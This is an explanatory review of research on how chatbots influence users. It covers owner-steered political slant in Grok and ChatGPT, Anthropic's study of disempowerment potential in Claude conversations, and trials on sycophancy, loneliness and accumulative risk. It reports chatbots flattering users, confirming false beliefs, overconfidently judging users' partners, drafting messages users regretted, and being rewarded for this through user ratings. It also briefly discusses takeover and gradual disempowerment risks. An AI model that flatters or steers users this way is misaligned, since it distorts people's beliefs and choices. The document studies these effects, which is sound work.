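3. People believe what it tells them.
4. Rival sources do not cancel the effect.

Few Americans ask chatbots how to vote. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8 per cent of 5,273 American adults surveyed in October were using chatbots for election information. Two fifths of that group, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. Only some of them use Grok. In another Pew survey, 49 per cent of adults used chatbots and 8 per cent used Grok, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*.

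A rough calculation shows why this matters. If Grok's users seek election information as often as other chatbot users, about one in six of them does, which is 1.3 per cent of adults. Suppose that Grok moves each of them by 12.9 points on some issue. The average opinion in the country then moves by

0.013 × 12.9 ≈ 0.17 points

at first, and by about 0.02 points after ten months if the effect fades as it did in the trials.

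Those figures could be too low, because people can see a chatbot's political answers without asking for them. Many read Grok's public replies to others on X, and about 60 per cent of American adults say they read the AI summaries above search results. The owner of a search engine could therefore reach far more people than Musk can through Grok. Frequent chatbot users might also encounter the same slant again before its effect wears off, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that politics enters more conversations just after the media call an election result, when it is too late to affect the vote.

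xAI withdrew the instructions of May and July 2025 soon after they caused an outcry, but a milder bias can last. Researchers at Princeton had users in five states ask ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts before and after the 2026 midterms. On a scale from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), its answers about the news averaged −0.93 before the vote and −0.92 after, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026).

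This shows that a slant can be stable, but not that an owner can choose one and keep it. After a year of Musk's fixes, *The Washington Post* still found 40 per cent of Grok's answers left-leaning and 33 per cent right-leaning, according to *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026) in The Western Journal, a conservative outlet. Personalisation can also work against an owner, because a chatbot that tells Democrats and Republicans what each of them likes to hear is poorly suited to moving both in one direction. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party when it could draw on its memory of that user, although this difference was no longer statistically clear after the election.

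Companies can change a chatbot's political answers without users noticing, though. Before the midterms, ChatGPT explicitly recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. About a week after the vote, when the researchers asked whom the user should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616. It had also stopped citing Democracy Works, the official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into it. The researchers can't tell whether the end of the election or the past tense of the question caused the change. They noticed it only because they had run the same test twice.

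The claim that people believe chatbots has the best experimental support. In the 2025 trials, a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 7 points, even without a conversation. Jillian Fisher, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, found that people of either party were more likely to mirror a biased model's views after a few interactions with it, according to The Western Journal. Her study is closer to Grok's case than a debate about an assigned issue is.

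The main doubt is whether people outside a paid study would talk to a chatbot for as long as the participants did. Conversations in the 2026 trials lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such sustained attention is hard to reproduce elsewhere. Someone who asks Grok about a tax plan may read two sentences and close the app. People who choose a chatbot advertised as "non-woke" may also agree with it already, leaving fewer people to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports trials in which a short warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade.

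Americans still have plenty of rival sources. Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, an article on another Pew survey, reports that in December 2025, 36 per cent said they turned first to a preferred news organisation for breaking news and only 1 per cent to a chatbot. Participants in the 2026 trials had months of access to newspapers, friends and other chatbots before they rated the issues again. Those sources may have caused some of the fall from 12.9 points to 1.9, though forgetting could also explain it.

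But people may consult rival sources less often as they rely more on AI. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, reports that people clicked on links to other websites less often when Google showed them an AI summary. Search Engine Journal puts the figures at 8 per cent of searches with a summary and 15 per cent without. Opposite slants in rival chatbots, like the two Convovo tested, offset each other only for someone who uses both. If one neighbour asks only Grok and the other only ChatGPT, their views may move further apart while the national average stays the same.

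Competition among chatbots offers little protection where a government steers all of them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A user there who distrusts one chatbot's answer about the Communist Party can switch to another, but that one has to follow the same rule.

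## One and a half million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations that people had started for their own reasons, unlike those in persuasion experiments, where researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. It used a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had posts at the University of Toronto.

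### What "disempowerment potential" means

The study is about "situational disempowerment", its term for the extent to which people's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Anthropic's summary gives the example of a user who is going through a rough patch in a relationship and asks Claude whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude simply agrees, the user may come to believe something false about the partner. If Claude advises putting self-protection before communication, it may override something the user values more. If Claude drafts a confrontational message and the user sends it unchanged, the user may later regret it.

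Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, because transcripts rarely reveal people's values or later actions. A conversation has this potential if it is of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who has the potential to disempower patients by controlling prescriptions and shaping how they understand their own health, though a good doctor may not disempower anyone. In the incident databases' terms, a conversation with severe potential is closer to a hazard than to an incident.

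In the relationship example, a reader of the transcript can see that Claude called the partner manipulative, but not whether the partner is. Under the study's rating instructions, confident claims about what another person thinks or feels count as distortion, because Claude can't know such things. In one group of conversations rated moderate, Claude told users with great certainty that their spouses were abusive. Some of those spouses presumably were, so Claude was right in those cases, though still overconfident.

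### How often it occurred

To protect users' privacy, Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which language models read the conversations and researchers see only totals and summaries. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with almost no relevance to the study, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or about 7 per cent of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from none to severe. It also wrote short summaries, which software sorted into clusters of similar behaviour.

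For beliefs, a mild rating means that Claude flattered the user or let a small error pass. Moderate means that it supported a questionable belief, and severe that it confirmed a delusion or made up information. For actions, severe means that the user handed over many decisions in several areas of life. Anthropic's summary gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
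|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates can't simply be added, because one conversation may count in more than one row. About 1 conversation in 700 would have some kind of severe potential if the three groups never overlapped, and 1 in 1,300 if they overlapped completely.

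Unlike the lawsuits and the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a random sample includes conversations in which nothing went wrong, so it can be used to estimate how often things go wrong.

Even a low rate can produce many severe conversations. A hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, one in a thousand of them severe, would have 10,000 severe conversations a day, or 70,000 a week. Those could involve 70,000 people with one such conversation each, or 10,000 people who have one every day. The study can't distinguish between such cases because it did not follow users from one conversation to the next.

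### Where the rates were higher

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The figure was about 5 per cent for healthcare and for society and culture, although the chart in Anthropic's summary puts all three topics slightly higher. It was close to zero for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. The overall rates therefore depend heavily on how many people use Claude to write code. A companion app with no programmers among its users could have a much higher rate even if it handled personal questions exactly as Claude does.

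Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowering in themselves. The most common was user vulnerability, such as being in an acute crisis, and about 1 in 300 conversations showed it at a severe level. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200 and severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500. In about 1 in 3,900, users treated Claude as a supreme authority, for instance by calling it "Master" and asking its permission to sleep. Disempowerment potential generally rose with the severity of each factor.

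This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same model rated both scales from the same text, and their definitions overlap. The instructions give "I only trust your ethical guidance" as an example of severe potential for distorted value judgments, and "you know better than me" as an example of moderate deference to authority. A user who writes either sentence could easily score on both.

### Users who acted and regretted it

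In some conversations, users wrote that they had acted on what Claude told them. Opus found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in about 720 conversations (0.048 per cent of the sample) and signs that users had acted against their own values in about 270 (0.018 per cent). It found no such cases for value judgments.

Some of the users with false beliefs had sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most still held those beliefs. Others had sent messages drafted by Claude to romantic interests, relatives or former partners, and many regretted it immediately. The summaries include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", though these are illustrations, not exact quotations.

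This is the closest the study comes to observed harm. A user telling Claude that sending its message was a mistake is good evidence of regret, but it doesn't show that the user would have written a better message alone, since people also regret messages they wrote themselves. The true number could be higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the same chat to say so. It could also be lower, because the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to check these ratings against.

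### Why users liked these conversations

Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which also shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 of these conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, values or actions.

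Users who appeared to have acted against their values gave below-average ratings. This follows partly from how Opus identified these cases, because regret was one of the signs it looked for. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, which suggests they had not noticed anything wrong.

The comparison may exaggerate how much users liked risky conversations. Across all rated conversations, the share with a thumbs-up rose from 76 per cent in October 2024 to 84 per cent a year later. Risky conversations were also more common in the later months, so they would have been rated somewhat above the average for the whole period even if users were indifferent to the risk.

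Companies may train later models on such ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 invented conversations. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering.

In one example, a user with a deadline who has not eaten by one in the afternoon asks Claude to decide what to do next. Both replies advise eating and then going back to work, but one gives orders and the other asks which option sounds more doable. Only the reply that gave orders counted as disempowering, and the preference model scored it much higher. Telling a hungry person to eat seems unlikely to do much harm. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grading model sometimes classified identical advice differently depending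 on whether it came with a phrase such as "but you know best".

### The rise during 2025

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10 per cent. Personal subjects became more common over the same period, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the share also rose within those subjects.

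Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the sharp increase. But the rise continued gradually over several months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the new models alone caused it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started to leave ratings. Claude may also have made fewer obvious mistakes. If fewer people clicked thumbs-down over broken code, personal conversations would make up more of the feedback even if they were no more common in ordinary use.

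The researchers couldn't separate these explanations. They had to rely on feedback because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. A second random sample, rated with the same instructions, would be a much better test of whether the rate is rising.

### How far to trust the ratings

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus's ratings matched the person's in 74 per cent of the 350 comparisons and were within one level in 96 per cent. That is reasonable agreement on a subjective question, but 50 conversations are too few to validate a rate of 1 in 1,300.

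A commenter under *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum copy of Anthropic's announcement, suspected that the rate of false alarms alone could exceed the reported rate. OpenAI's figure for suicidal users has the same problem. The first screening makes this less likely here, because it removed most of the harmless conversations before Opus read any. Opus rated about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations it read, or 1 per cent, as severe for distorted beliefs. But if it wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 200 of the conversations it read, about half of the severe cases would be false alarms, and a sample of 50 conversations is too small to detect an error rate that low.

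The study wrongly counted some conversations and missed others. Among the conversations rated for treating Claude as an authority, the second most common type was the reverse, in which users had Claude call them "Master". In a separate test, the screening model discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture and not a precise measurement.

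The cluster descriptions need even more caution. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers who use the same kind of tool that Claude's descriptions tend to be uncharitable, and may label agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". It advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends ratings on fixed scales instead. The rates in the table come from such scales, but the finding that distorted beliefs usually escalated during a conversation comes from 132 cluster descriptions, so it is much less certain.

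Anthropic was reporting on its own product, as in its threat intelligence, and this time it also used its own model to rate the conversations. It did publish some unflattering results, including the higher user ratings, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *Who's in Charge?*. But outsiders can't rate the same conversations again, because Anthropic doesn't release them.

Anthropic has since given outsiders some access. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a trial in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups chose their own questions and could publish inconvenient findings, but they received only totals and descriptions of clusters of conversations. None set out to repeat the disempowerment study.

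### ChatGPT histories and public collections

Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, but nobody appears to have repeated the study with another company's conversations. The nearest comparison is *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. This gave the researchers about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026 and let them follow the same person for years.

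In May 2024, about 40 per cent of participants treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once that month, and by mid-2025 the share was nearly 70 per cent. Conversations about health and mental health also made up a larger share with GPT-4o than with the earlier GPT-3.5. These trends are consistent with people growing more willing to bring personal matters to a chatbot, which is one possible explanation for the rise in Claude's feedback.

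The share of conversations in which participants followed a suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11 to almost 50 per cent. Answering a simple follow-up question from ChatGPT also counted as following a suggestion, so the rise does not necessarily mean that its influence grew. Karnam and colleagues did not measure whether participants' beliefs became less accurate or whether they regretted anything. They also accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excluded anyone who had tried ChatGPT and soon stopped using it.

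Researchers without access to a company's data can use WildChat, a public collection of about 4.7 million conversations. OpenAI had its models continue conversations from WildChat and found that the results predicted failure rates in real use surprisingly well, even though the conversations were two to three years old. An outside team could use the same method to compare how often different models confirm a delusion or make a decision for the user.

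WildChat is much less useful for studying how people change. Its users knew that their conversations would be shared, which may have affected what they wrote. Karnam and colleagues also found that nearly 95 per cent of them had only one conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) tried to link conversations from the same person through scrambled internet addresses. Even after removing 677,000 conversations that probably came from shared networks, it presents its results about individual users cautiously.

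## Slow harm from ordinary use

Some researchers worry that everyday use of chatbots might slowly weaken people's judgement, relationships or institutions without causing any event that somebody could report. Collections of conversations could easily miss this kind of harm, because even very large ones rarely follow the same person for long.

### The Trajectory Neglect Thesis

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li and colleagues argue that safety assessments underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use, because assessors concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single replies and identifiable incidents. They call this claim the "Trajectory Neglect Thesis" and the danger "accumulative risk", meaning risk that develops through the repetition, order and persistence of exchanges and the feedback between them.

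Li and colleagues invented an example in which a user keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is acceptable, as in the case of the student who slowly withdrew from her flatmates. But the chatbot picks up which explanations the user accepts and tailors its reassurance more and more closely, until the user finds it hard to consider any other view. Li and colleagues don't claim such cases are typical, and they accept that repetition can also help people learn or feel supported.

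The idea builds on earlier work about existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or future potential. In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until it can't withstand a further shock. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues similarly argued that governments and markets have served people partly because they depended on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI takes over those roles, ordinary people could lose their influence without anyone planning it.

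For everyday chatbot use to do slow, hidden damage, four things would have to be true:

1. Repeated use changes people.
2. The changes accumulate.
3. They are harmful.
4. Present checks would miss them.

### Assigned use and chosen use

The best way to find out whether chatbots change people is to randomly assign which chatbot they use and how. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment of this kind with 981 people. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology randomly assigned participants to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The nine groups exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence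 on the chatbot and problematic use.

According to the updated report, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

Only the comparison between assigned groups is good evidence of cause and effect. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a clear difference at the end probably comes from the assignment. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum. A woman whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, which would add to the correlation between use and loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect on her.

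Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), from the University of British Columbia, describes a trial there that included groups without a chatbot. For two weeks, 296 first-year students each either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although the researchers had tried to make it an ideal supportive friend. It doesn't seem to have made anyone lonelier, but students who talk to a chatbot instead of a classmate may miss out on contact that would have helped.

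### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers paid people to stop using AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers blocked more than thirty AI assistants in the participants' browsers, for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. Few participants had been using ChatGPT mainly for company. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84 per cent of them, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

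Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations. In a group of 100 people ranked from least to most lonely, a change of that size would move someone from the middle to about 46th place. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but there was no significant effect on participants' emotional state or wider well-being.

Some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. In written answers, 41.5 per cent of the two-week group described better social interactions, and 42.3 per cent described little or no change.

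There are several reasons for caution. Participants knew how long they had gone without AI, and people who give it up for a study that keeps asking about their social lives may expect to feel less lonely. In the two-week group, 86 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent in the one-day group. If the people who dropped out of the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, their absence alone would make the two-week group look less lonely by comparison. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar results after adjusting for the uneven dropout, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Participants had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably missed people who felt they couldn't do without it.

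Fang and colleagues found that heavier use correlated with loneliness. If the use were causing the loneliness, the heaviest users in the trial should have gained most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no such pattern, which is some evidence that the correlation is mostly not an effect of the chatbot. This evidence isn't strong, because participants estimated their own daily use and the study left out light users.

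### Warm and flattering chatbots

Other trials varied how the chatbot behaved. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the chatbot by directly changing the model's internal activity. The coldest was formal and impersonal, while the warmest joked, simulated emotions and showed an interest in the user.

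People who talked to the warmer versions became more attached than those who talked to the colder ones. On a 100-point scale, they felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 10 points better understood. But the warmth had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. For emotional health, the difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.05). This rules out all but very small average differences over those four weeks, though again only between one kind of chatbot and another.

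*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Participants either had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had no assigned chatbot. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but did not spend less time with other people.

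That difference is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. Three of the four main outcomes did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself. The fourth was whom people would rather ask for advice. Both groups still preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group. The effects may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, where flattery should matter most.

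People also act on what a chatbot tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. Nearly 60 per cent of the control group, who had talked about hobbies, said the same. The two groups did not differ in lasting well-being.

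Chatbots change people somewhat, most clearly in how they feel about the chatbot. The effects on the rest of their lives have been small or undetectable.

### Do the changes build up?

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it knew anything about them. But the study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so the changes could partly come from answering the same questions five times.

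Some effects wear off with repetition. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people initially found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased by about 2 points a week, with most of the increase in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot.

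Kirk and colleagues compare this to mild dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They found both rising sadness and falling enjoyment in 23 per cent of participants. But if a separate coin toss had decided whether each measure rose or fell, about 25 per cent would have shown the same pattern. The difference between the warm and cold chatbots is more informative, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

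In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and persisted, which does not show that the effect accumulates. The best experimental sign of accumulation comes from Zhao and colleagues. The difference in daily social contact between their two groups widened over the fortnight, and people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer had a larger drop in loneliness when they stopped using it. However, the researchers did not assign how long people had held an account, and early adopters may differ from later ones in many ways.

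Two weeks after the trial ended, the group that had gone without AI for longer was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. They said they were still using AI less, so the difference may come from continued lighter use rather than a lasting effect of the original two weeks.

None of these trials had people use or avoid chatbots for longer than about a month. Longer studies have had to observe people who chose for themselves whether to use them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. They found a link between chatbot use and loneliness that ran in both directions. Folk told 404 Media that he would not call it a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more likely to use a chatbot.

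*Living with AI Companions* (2026) compared users of social chatbots at two points in time and found that sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being. It linked this to less contact with other people, which fits the idea that chatbots displace human company. Folk's caution applies here too, because someone who loses touch with friends for another reason may keep turning to a chatbot.

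### From change to harm

A man who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning his mother saves time but misses a conversation with her. Whether that harms him depends on what else they would have talked about and how often he phones her anyway.

The clearest sign of lower well-being comes from a different comparison in Kirk and colleagues' trial, which also assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or politics. After a month, the emotional group scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health than the political group. The conversations may not have hurt them, because the emotional group was no worse off than a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation with the chatbot, while the political group was slightly better off than that group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who discussed their feelings may have missed a benefit, but the trial did not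 randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

Chatbots can also help. Diel and colleagues cite early reviews that find them promising as clinical tools for mental health. Those reviews typically cover chatbots built for clinical use and supervised by clinicians, so they don't show what happens when someone confides in a general-purpose chatbot without supervision.

The evidence on judgement is more limited. Diel and colleagues found 15 articles on what they call cognitive overreliance. These associate relying on chatbots with poorer cognitive and academic performance, but students who are already struggling may rely on chatbots more. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent and more autonomous at the follow-up, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the two weeks, and people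 can feel more competent without reasoning better.

None of these trials examined institutions. Li and colleagues suggest that an organisation could reinforce a bias by relying on similar AI recommendations in many decisions. Suppose all the housing offices in a region use the same chatbot to summarise applications, and it slightly understates the needs of people who write briefly. Each error would be too small for anyone to complain about, and no official would read enough summaries to notice the pattern. A trial that gave some residents a chatbot and others none would also miss this bias, because both groups would apply to the same offices.

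Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects on individuals can matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product. If a chatbot raised everyone's loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and loneliness followed a bell curve, the share of people more than two standard deviations lonelier than the old average would rise from 2.3 to 2.9 per cent, or by about six people in every thousand. This calculation assumes that everyone's loneliness rises by the same amount, but the same average increase could also come from a large effect on a few people, or from harm to some and a smaller benefit to others.

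### What safety checks look at

Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, observe that existing safeguards still mostly judge one turn of a conversation at a time, by criteria that are the same for every user. They propose estimating how far a user's relationship with the chatbot has developed and choosing replies that are unlikely to make it harmful. Their model has five stages:

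1. The user treats the chatbot as a tool.
2. The user attributes thoughts and feelings to it.
3. The user adapts to the social role it seems to play.
4. Emotional attachment extends into daily life.
5. The chatbot displaces human relationships.

Picano and Niyato tested how well this protects users only in simulation, so the trial evidence is a useful check on the stages themselves. Most people in Zhao and colleagues' study seem to have been at the first stage, yet they saw more of other people once they stopped using AI. If so, a chatbot can displace some human contact without the user becoming attached to it. A monitor that looked for signs of affection would miss this effect in users who only make practical requests, such as asking for a recipe.

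The claim that present checks would miss slow harm is therefore the best supported of the four. Incident databases record events, content filters catch bad replies, and even Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations did not follow users from one conversation to the next. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that a chatbot is safe for sustained use just because a sample of its replies contains no unacceptable ones. That warning is sound even if sustained use turns out to be harmless, but the limits of these checks are not evidence that slow harm is occurring.

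### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want a trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and they accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. To compare how often something happens in two equal groups, the number of people they need in each is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and 7.85 comes from the 80 and 5 per cent. Suppose 2 per cent of people develop some problem without a chatbot and 3 per cent with one. The sum in square brackets is then 0.0487, the squared difference is 0.0001, and *n* is about 3,800.

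For a difference between two averages of *d* standard deviations, the corresponding formula is 2 × 7.85 / *d*².

| Difference between the groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations | about 175 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | about 1,570 |
| 2 per cent and 3 per cent | about 3,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |

Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations and found one of 0.10. Surveying the same people several times makes a trial more sensitive than it appears in the table, so the finding could well be right. But small effects that barely reach significance often shrink in replications.

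The table also helps in interpreting the null results. Fang and colleagues had about 327 people in each of their text and voice groups. That was enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, but they could easily have missed one of 0.10.

Such trials are far too small to detect rare, severe harm. If a month of chatbot use raised the risk of a psychotic episode from 1 to 2 in 10,000, a trial with 500 people using the chatbot and 500 not using it would have an expected 0.1 episodes in the chatbot group, and about a 90 per cent chance of none. Even if none of the 500 chatbot users had an episode, the true risk could still be as high as about 60 in 10,000. Among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, one extra case in 10,000 would mean 90,000 people.

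A trial is also likely to be safer than ordinary use. Luettgau and colleagues had software screen every reply and replace the ones it flagged as harmful. Without this screening, about 1 per cent of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. In a pilot for the DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional, and they changed its instructions to prevent this. Both precautions were right, but they mean the results apply to a chatbot with more safeguards than the one many people use at home.

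### The comparison with social media

Li and colleagues use social media as a guide to what slow harm from chatbots might look like. A feed can consist entirely of acceptable posts and still give someone a persistently narrow view. They describe a theory of "reinforcing spirals", in which people choose posts that fit their interests, the posts strengthen those interests, and the stronger interests affect what they choose next. They also cite research in which users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage later expressed more of it.

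A chatbot might strengthen this loop. Unlike a feed, which mostly selects from existing posts, a chatbot can write a new answer to the user's latest objection. Users also tell it directly what they fear or want, and it may remember this in later conversations. The same chatbot may advise them on work, money and love. Some evidence suggests that people would choose such a loop. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 55 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

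Li and colleagues call the tighter loop a hypothesis, and the trials only partly support it. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, giving the chatbot personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations had no effect on emotional or social health, even though users clearly noticed its memory.

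The larger problem with the comparison is that researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in anxiety and depression among teenagers. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, objected in a review for *Nature* that researchers looking for such large effects had mostly found small, mixed or no associations, and that distressed teenagers may simply use social media more. The correlation in Fang and colleagues' trial leaves the same doubt about the direction of cause and effect.

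Experiments suggest that social media has small average effects. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to give up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election, and their emotional state improved by about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Zhao and colleagues' 0.10 for loneliness is similar in size, though it measures something else. Such experiments can't settle whether social media harms teenagers. A girl who deletes Instagram for six weeks still goes to a school where everyone else uses it, and a six-week break can't undo or reproduce the effects of several years of use.

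Averages may also hide large differences between people. Li and colleagues cite a study in which social media use was associated with better mood for some adolescents, worse mood for others and little or no change for the rest. The history of social media is therefore a reason to study chatbots for years and to look at individuals as well as averages. But slow harm from social media hasn't been proven, so it can't be used to predict slow harm from chatbots.

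### Can the claim be refuted?

Critics can reasonably object that a claim of slow harm without incidents is impossible to refute, because someone who believes it can explain away almost any result. If chatbot users seem well, the believer can say the damage is too subtle to measure, and if they still seem well in five years, that it needs longer to build up.

A prediction of slow harm can be disproved if researchers name the outcome, the period and the comparison group in advance. For example, they could predict that adults who keep using ChatGPT for six months will be at least 0.1 standard deviations lonelier than similar adults assigned to go without it. With about 3,100 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend roughly 0.05 standard deviations on either side of the result, so a result close to zero would show that the prediction was wrong.

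Some predictions of this kind have already failed. Zhao and colleagues registered two main predictions about how giving up AI would affect people, one for loneliness and one for emotional state, and only the loneliness prediction held up. Their main analysis used a different statistical model from the one they had registered, but an analysis close to the original plan gave similar estimates.

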